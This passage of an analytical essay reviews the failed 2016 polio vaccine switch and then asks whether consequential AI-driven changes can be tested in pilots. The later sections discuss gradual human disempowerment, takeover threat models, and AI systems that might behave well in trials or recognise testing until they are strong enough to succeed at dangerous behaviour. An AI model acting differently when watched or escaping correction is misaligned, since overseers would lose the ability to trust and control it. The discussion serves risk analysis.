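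These were transitional effects. Most children still had some immunity from the old vaccine, and the virus had more room to spread as that immunity faded and more babies were born. From the third year onwards, the number of children paralysed by vaccine-derived type 2 virus changed as follows:

| Year after the switch | Children paralysed | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 7 |
| 4 | 544 | 21 |
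| 5 | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 | 758 | 20 |
| 7 | 601 | 20 |

### The 2024 evaluation

GPEI's managing committee eventually commissioned a formal review from two outside consultants, Natalia Molodecky and the same Roland Sutter. Their *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024) concluded that "the switch was a failure". Over eight years, vaccine-derived type 2 virus had reached 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them. GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks.

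People sometimes quote a harsher phrase, "unqualified failure", from an April draft, Molodecky and Sutter's *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV)*. The final report, dated 30 September 2024, omits the word "unqualified".

The final report blames the failure mainly on the programme's inability to stop outbreaks. Vaccination teams often covered too small an area, arrived too late or missed too many children. In the fourth year, 42% of virus detections were outside the areas where teams had recently vaccinated. In 44% of cases, the next campaign came more than three months after headquarters heard about the virus. Pakistan and Syria, which ran large campaigns, quickly stopped their first outbreaks after the switch. This suggests that the failure was avoidable, although the same methods might not have worked in eastern Congo.

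Outbreak response was especially hard because the emergency vaccine contained the virus that the switch was meant to remove. If a campaign missed too many children, the vaccine could start another outbreak. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Molodecky and Sutter counted 26 emergences of vaccine-derived type 2 virus, 22 of them from vaccine used inside the country. A more genetically stable vaccine became available in 2021, but by May 2024 it had also caused at least 15 emergences.

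By then, strict rules on handling type 2 virus had led manufacturers to stop producing the vaccine in bulk, so the programme could neither return to the old routine nor quickly replace its emergency doses. It had first planned a stockpile of 750 million doses, then settled for 519 million on the assumption that outbreaks would become rarer each year. It used about 110 million doses in the third year and roughly the same number in the fourth, although cases rose more than sixfold. The containment rules made sense if the switch worked, since a leak from a factory could have started an outbreak, but they removed the option of returning to the old vaccine, which would have been most valuable if the switch failed.

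### How much of the harm came from the switch

Cases per year rose about eightfold after the switch, from about 50 to more than 400. Molodecky and Sutter report a tenfold rise because they compare the total for the eight years after the switch with the 318 cases in the six years and four months before it.

The switch also prevented some paralysis. At WHO's earlier estimate of 100 to 200 cases a year, the old vaccine would have directly paralysed 800 to 1,600 people over eight years. Outbreaks at the earlier rate would have paralysed another 400 or so. On this rough count, keeping the old vaccine would have led to 1,200 to 2,000 cases, compared with more than 3,300 after the switch. The difference could be smaller, because outbreaks might have become more common anyway as countries ran fewer preventive campaigns, or larger, because the 3,300 excludes children whom the emergency vaccine probably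 paralysed directly. The switch still looks like a serious failure, but keeping the old vaccine may have led to more than half as much paralysis.

The evaluators do not blame the lack of a pilot, and an ordinary pilot might not have helped. The Americas, most of Europe and much of South-East Asia stayed free of these outbreaks, so a trial there would probably have looked like a success. A trial in northern Nigeria might have exposed the weak response, but it would have put children there at high risk. The programme could have tested the response more rigorously, for example by requiring the countries at greatest risk to show that they could vaccinate enough children within weeks of an alarm.

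The need for synchrony was also less certain than it seemed in 2015. The United States had stopped using oral polio vaccine in 2000 and relied on injections, while much of the world still used the oral vaccine. In Egypt, where more than 95% of children were vaccinated, vaccine-derived type 2 virus circulated between 2020 and 2022 but paralysed nobody. Countries with good routine vaccination can apparently withdraw the oral vaccine early at fairly low risk, whereas those with weak programmes are more at risk from virus arriving from neighbouring countries.

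Molodecky and Sutter suggest that GPEI consider making the next withdrawal, of the vaccine against types 1 and 3, region by region. Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific would stop first, then South-East Asia, and finally Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean. This would give the organisers experience and limit early mistakes to places that could handle them. But it would leave the hardest regions until last, and success in Europe would be weak evidence that withdrawal would succeed in Nigeria. Regions that had stopped would also remain exposed to virus from those that had not, which was the original reason for stopping everywhere at once.

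### Defining failure in advance

Before the 2016 switch, nobody had specified what would count as failure or what the programme would do if it occurred. Molodecky and Sutter think this helps explain why leaders were slow to change course even after cases began rising steeply. They recommend that the next plan define success and failure beforehand and specify what to do in either case. A separate group of critics would prepare a plan B, progress would be reviewed every three months, and a final judgement would follow at the end of the second year.

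The choice of measure would matter as much as the date. Two years after the 2016 switch, only four countries had reported cases, so anyone judging by case numbers might well have called the switch a success. A rule based on how long outbreaks lasted would have worked better. The programme already aimed to stop each outbreak within 120 days, and it was clearly missing that target in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It could also have tracked how many children lacked immunity, or how many months the stockpile would last if outbreaks kept growing.

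Molodecky and Sutter also want manufacturers to keep making the withdrawn vaccines at their earlier rate, so that countries could return to them. GPEI would promise to buy emergency vaccine for more than five years after the withdrawal, and that period would restart after each outbreak. Keeping the factories running would be expensive, but type 1 virus paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2. A failure on the same scale could therefore paralyse about ten times as many people.

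They thought in 2024 that the programme would need at least five years of maximum effort before it was ready. GPEI's *Global OPV Stockpile Strategy 2026-2029* (2026) now aims to certify the end of wild type 1 polio by the end of 2027 and to eliminate vaccine-derived type 2 virus by the end of 2029. The world has never really stopped using type 2 vaccine. Between the switch and the end of 2025, GPEI released more than 3.5 billion doses of it to fight outbreaks in 52 countries, an average of about 360 million a year, compared with some 2 billion doses of the old vaccine each year before the switch.

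In the World Health Organization's African region, health workers recorded 183 detections of polio between January and July 2026, a third fewer than in 2024, and five countries ended outbreaks, according to Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (2026). But 133 of those detections were vaccine-derived type 2. allAfrica's *Countries in the Horn of Africa and Yemen Recommit* (2026) reports that Yemen's outbreak has paralysed 452 children since 2021, and that Somalia still has an outbreak first detected in 2017. Wild polio is still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the World Health Organization's vaccine advisers fear that war in the Middle East could spread polioviruses further, according to CNA's *Vaccines facing misinformation spike* (2026).

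It is unclear whether the next withdrawal will happen everywhere at once. The advisers' polio group discussed a "phased withdrawal" in February 2026, according to TV360 Nigeria's *Polio Eradication* (2026), but GPEI's August strategy still describes the withdrawal as synchronised. The strategy requires stockpiles of type 1 and type 3 vaccine before the withdrawal goes ahead. GPEI's *Shaping the path to a polio free world and beyond* (2025) proposes that new governing bodies oversee the withdrawal as the partnership closes. Molodecky and Sutter had found that the programme's leadership changed during the critical phase of the 2016 switch, and they advised against letting that happen again.

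## Whether the most consequential AI proposals are the least testable

Currencies, arms treaties, the atmosphere and human heredity are all very important, and changes to them are hard to test on a small scale. If the same is true of big changes in general, people will have the least evidence about the plans where a mistake would do the most harm, and a powerful AI planner might propose many such plans.

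### Local effects and interaction effects

The universal effect of a change has two parts:

universal effect = local effect + interaction effect

The interaction effect is whatever everyone else's adoption adds to the local effect or takes away from it, and a small pilot measures little of it. Four earlier examples divide as follows:

| Change | Local effect | Interaction effect | Universal effect |
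|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching job seekers | +35 points | −35 points | 0 |
| Switching to a new file format | −6 | +10 | +4 |
| Holding back a weapon, with three rival powers | −4 | +10 | +6 |
| Leaving TikTok for four weeks | −$55 | +$79 | +$24 |

In every row the interaction effect is at least as large as the local effect and has the opposite sign. But three of the four examples are invented and all of them illustrate how pilots fail, so they are poor evidence that large changes usually work this way.

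A better argument is that a change's local effect stays the same as adoption spreads while its interaction effect grows, so the interaction effect can more easily outweigh the local one in changes that cover a country or the world. Suppose a change is worth 100 to each adopter, and each adopter takes 0.001 from every other person. In a pilot with 1,000 people, each participant loses about 1 to the others and still gains 99. If a million people adopt the change, each loses about 1,000 and ends up 900 worse off. This argument assumes that everyone affects everyone else, as people do when they share an atmosphere or a market price. If each adopter affected only 50 acquaintances, each person would lose only 0.05 under universal adoption, and the pilot would predict the result almost exactly.

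The development economist Lant Pritchett thinks the pattern holds in poverty reduction. In *Randomizing Development* (2019), he argues that countries escape poverty through more productive economies, more responsive governments, more capable administrations and more equal treatment of citizens. These are features of a whole society, so researchers cannot give them to some households and withhold them from others. He estimates that the gains are orders of magnitude larger than the best anti-poverty programmes can offer. In his data, no country with a median income above about $3,000 a year, adjusted for local prices, had more than 10% of its people living on less than $1.90 a day.

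That figure is less informative than it looks, because a country's median income and its poverty rate both come from the same distribution of incomes and so are bound to move together. It also does not show which reforms make a country richer, and a sweeping, untestable reform could make a country poorer. In *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*, Ogden (2020) argues that researchers who run trials have steadily adapted to such criticisms. The Kenyan cash experiment, which measured effects on a whole local economy, fits his account.

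### Large changes that people could test

Polio vaccination is a clear counterexample to the idea that the most consequential changes are the least testable. In 1954 researchers gave about 200,000 American schoolchildren Jonas Salk's vaccine and another 200,000 a dummy injection. Paralytic polio struck 33 children in the first group and 115 in the second. The disease had paralysed about 21,000 Americans in 1952, and ten years later it paralysed fewer than 1,000.

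The trial did not satisfy every condition for a good pilot. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) lists herd immunity among the effects that break the usual assumption of no interference. But vaccinated children mostly protect others, so herd immunity added to a local effect that was already large. A government that relied on the trial would have underestimated the benefit but still made the right decision.

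Some modest changes are harder to test than more consequential ones. In a charity's trial in Kenya, extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores. Tessa Bold and her colleagues reported in 2018 that the gain appeared again when a charity ran a larger version but vanished when the government ran it, so the first trial was a poor guide to a national programme.

The table sorts these and other cases. The ratings of consequence are rough judgements.

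| Case | Consequence | How it breaks the conditions for a pilot | What people can still test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccination | Very large | Adopters affect others, mostly for the better | Protection and side effects in each child |
| High-yield wheat | Very large | The effect depends on scale, since bigger harvests lower prices | The yield of each field |
| Contract teachers | Modest | The effect depends on scale, since governments and charities run schemes differently | A version that the government runs |
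| A new file format | Modest | The effect depends on how many people adopt | Whether the software and converters work |
| A common currency | Large | Important effects take years and need a whole economy | Payment systems |
| A global halt to advanced AI | Very large | One absent power can cancel the benefit | Inspections |
| Sulphur in the stratosphere | Very large | Everyone is affected, including people who refuse | Aircraft and the first hours of particle growth |
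| Heritable gene editing | Large | Effects take generations, and nobody can recall them | Editing accuracy, and the record of natural variants |
| Handing work and authority to AI | Very large | All four conditions may fail | Performance on single tasks |

In these cases, how consequential a change is and how hard it is to test are only loosely related. The two very large changes that people could test well have most of their effect inside one child's body or one farmer's field. A longer list of medical advances would weaken the pattern further, because doctors could try anaesthetics and antibiotics on individual patients. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether a pilot can test it. Better guides are how much of the benefit or harm depends on other people and how long it takes to appear.

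### What an AI origin adds

A planner might still propose untestable changes more often than people do, because people have already adopted many of the testable ones. Suppose 100 good reforms have yet to be adopted and a pilot could confirm half of them. If governments adopt 20% of the remaining testable reforms each year but only 5% of the untestable ones, about 5 testable and 30 untestable reforms will be left after ten years. A planner searching for large gains that people had missed would then find mostly untestable reforms. This is an argument rather than evidence. A planner might also invent new vaccines, which doctors could test in the ordinary way.

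An AI's proposals may also lie further from experience, where Gaus thought people's judgement was least reliable. Games provide some evidence that AI systems make unfamiliar choices. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move it estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000. But players learn within hours whether a strange move was good, whereas it might take decades to learn whether a strange constitution was. Systems that learn mainly from human writing may also favour familiar ideas, so the evidence from Go may not apply to policy.

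Countries often learn from each other because they do different things, but they may make the same choices if they all consult the same few AI systems. Suppose 100 governments follow the advice of three systems, and each system is equally likely to recommend or reject a reform. There is a one in eight chance that all 100 countries adopt the reform, leaving none for comparison. That would almost never happen if the governments decided separately. Even when the three systems disagree, the 100 countries provide only about three independent decisions, and countries that chose the same adviser probably resemble each other in other ways.

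Governments can lose their comparison groups even when AI isn't involved, as when most rich countries closed their schools within about two weeks of each other in March 2020. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) notes that randomised trials of such measures may not be practical or ethical, which makes it more important that some places choose differently.

It is uncertain whether AI advice would make governments more alike. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes leading AI research as concentrated in a few large companies, which makes it plausible that governments would receive similar advice. But he expects different regimes to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. If he is right, some comparisons between governments will still be possible, though they may be between countries as different as the United States and China.

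An AI system's conduct during a trial may also fail to predict its conduct once people can no longer withdraw it. Even without that problem, a successful trial shows less than people may assume. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, doctors and working methods it tested. A hospital that later replaces the model, or stops having doctors check its answers, is using a combination the trial did not test.

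### Handing over work and authority

Organisations are already handing work to AI systems, mostly one task at a time, and their pilots usually test whether the system does its task well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that every such replacement could look worthwhile while people as a whole lose control of their societies, even if no AI system plans a takeover or disobeys anyone.

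The argument starts from the reasons economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work. Workers receive about 60% of US output, so they have money to spend and businesses try to please them. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted.

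Pilots would miss the change. Suppose a government needs people to do 1,000 kinds of job, and it could survive a general strike if AI systems did 700 of them. It tries an AI system in the tax office, and refunds speed up and errors fall. Workers in the other 999 jobs can still bring the government to a halt, so the trial shows a benefit and no loss of workers' influence. The 700th trial shows much the same benefit, but by then a strike no longer works, and almost all of that harm comes from the interaction between the replacements.

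The usual checks may not help, because the economy and politics affect each other. If people lost their wages, voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Solving the economic problem this way would make it more important for politics to keep working, just as politics came under the same pressure.

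Restraint is hard to test locally too. A country that limited AI would give up some growth and perhaps some military strength. If its rivals did not follow, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. A pilot in one country would therefore show the drawbacks of restraint but not most of the benefit.

People might also notice the process too late to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. In the made-up example, workers could regain their leverage after the 700th replacement if enough of them still had the skills and the government would rehire them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

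Governments could at least watch for it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws have become. But governments would not know which levels are dangerous, because no real government knows its equivalent of 700. Researchers can also study the early stages now. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams did work that fitted human values less well but won customers because it was cheaper, people would start to lose influence before any AI system acted on its own.

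Jedlička thinks the scenario leaves out too much of society. In the versions he examines, every feedback makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process. This is a good reason to doubt that events would follow the scenario smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because a movement that began after the 700th replacement would have lost its strongest source of leverage.

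Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives off AI with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib reply that the original theory of rentier states concerned income from abroad, which a ruler could collect with the help of very few people. They argue that a government that taxed privately owned AI would still need payment from the owners, who could threaten to shut down production. If one company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or seize it. Redistribution would also keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers.

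They are right that a democracy that grows rich need not turn into an oil monarchy. Norway has a lot of oil and a responsive government. But their reply depends on governments continuing to obey election results, and Norway built its democracy while it needed its citizens to work and fight. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to help a government ignore an election. If people kept control of the police and the army, voters could probably protect their incomes. Otherwise, they might be unable to enforce their legal right to tax AI companies.

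*Position* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue that governments should tax AI companies on the text their models process before those governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. The paper also wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say. That outcome would look like a success in a trial that measured incomes or satisfaction.

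### The first critical attempt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes a more abrupt version of the problem. They argue that engineers can study and correct an AI system's mistakes while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but that once it is strong enough, a serious mistake could kill everyone. Safety methods would therefore have to work the first time they are used on such a system, after being tested only on weaker ones.

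They compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can shake the parts and cool them in a vacuum chamber, but they cannot repair the probe once it has left, and probes have failed because of something nobody thought to test. An AI system poses a further difficulty because it may understand that it is being tested.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered an earlier form of the argument in 2022. He agreed that people may get no second chance after a catastrophic failure, but disagreed that they can learn little beforehand, since researchers can build weaker systems that deceive or disobey and test which methods catch them. Others reply that AI may improve in many small steps, with each system closely resembling the one before, rather than in a single leap into unknown conditions.

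Small steps would help a lot if dangerous behaviour grew gradually. They would help less if a system behaved well until it was strong enough for dangerous behaviour to succeed, because the last test that was safe to run would look like all the earlier ones. As with the first 50 edited children, if 50 systems in a row behaved well, the next one could still carry a risk of up to 5.8%, even assuming it was of the same kind. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far results from weak systems apply to strong ones. Researchers can check this between today's weaker and stronger models, but not yet across the step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

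Both sides can accept doing as much testing as possible before the critical point. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a global halt because of the argument, but nobody can test the benefits of a halt in advance either.

### Deciding without a test

Elster would look for a principle of justice to settle such cases, but we cannot tell from justice alone whether a plan will leave people safe or in control. Four other answers address the lack of evidence more directly.

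Goldstein and Salib would rely on markets and democracy, suitably updated, because these institutions correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. Voters only have to see that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, without recognising the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib point out that Marx correctly saw dangerous trends in early industrial society but wrongly expected a crisis, partly because he underestimated how far democracies would adapt. Nobody in his time could have predicted the welfare state in detail, or the jobs that would replace coal mining.

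The main objection is that correction requires people to notice an error and still have the power to act on it. The workers who won higher wages and the vote had that power because factories needed them and they could strike. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken these means of correction. Elections are also national, so voters in Bangladesh cannot remove a foreign government whose sulphur has disturbed their monsoon. Democracy is probably the best of the four answers for mistakes that show up within a few years inside one country, a description that fits many policies but few of the hardest cases.

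In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) looks instead for a good intermediate position. He calls a society "viatopia" if it is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who does not know what career to choose but can see that a good education will help. Such a society would have wealth, knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and many options still open. He thinks Popper's method of fixing one urgent problem after another would give people no way to choose between several huge problems that arrived at once.

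People need much less foresight to aim for viatopia, a good position from which a society is on track, than to design a perfect society. But David Mathers, replying to the essay on viatopia, asks why anyone should expect to be better at describing viatopia than utopia. No pilot could settle whether a whole society was on track, because that would depend on how its institutions worked together over centuries.

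Goldstein and Salib worry about the formal definition of viatopia, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a small group has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, while a democracy could reach 45% for certain. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but only the coup could produce viatopia. MacAskill could fairly answer that he was defining a goal and had not told anyone to pursue it whatever the consequences. The example still shows why a threshold is a bad rule for choosing between risky plans.

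In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) also suggests reaching such a society in small steps. He imagines the leading AI country pausing frontier development for a month. Its leaders could then extend the pause if they needed more time, and they would know more than they do now. The month would also show whether companies complied and what was lost by waiting. However, he recognises that leaders could use the same method to entrench themselves, holding power for 10 years, then 20, then 40. Temporary measures can become permanent, as Britain's income tax did, and Jacob Watts objects in a comment that a series of longer and longer temporary constitutions could itself lock the world in.

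The long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have both promoted, is one form viatopia could take. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend as long as it needed debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. The best argument for it is that a delay of a few centuries is short compared with a mistake that could last for millions of years. More debate might not produce agreement, though, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could avoid major change for long enough. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A government that wanted 200 years to prepare for such changes would have to prevent them everywhere in the meantime, so the long reflection would depend on an untested world regime.

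MacAskill now says the reflection might not take long, because AI systems could do much of the thinking. People would still have to decide what to do with the answer. Requiring them to obey it would hand the most important decision of all to the AI systems. Goldstein and Salib say that people who were free to reject the answer might well do so whenever it surprised them.

A precautionary rule against irreversible steps requires less agreement about the future. People could adopt untested changes as long as they could reverse them, but would refuse changes that might do permanent harm on a vast scale. The 1992 Rio Declaration applied a milder form of this idea to the environment, stating that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The case for the rule is strongest when a mistake could end humanity,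 since no later benefit could make up for it. This case overlaps with the one for option value, but it would hold even if people expected to learn nothing by waiting.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution can forbid every choice, because doing nothing also carries risks. A ban on self-sustaining gene drives would rule out one irreversible change, but it might also allow malaria deaths that the drives could have prevented. A workable prohibition would therefore need a high threshold, such as a credible risk to a large part of humanity, and people would still disagree about which risks were credible.

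A ban also needs a specific step to forbid. Governments could refuse to let AI systems own property, or refuse to replace every police officer who might disobey an unlawful order. They would find it much harder to ban the 700 office replacements, because they could easily reverse any one of them.
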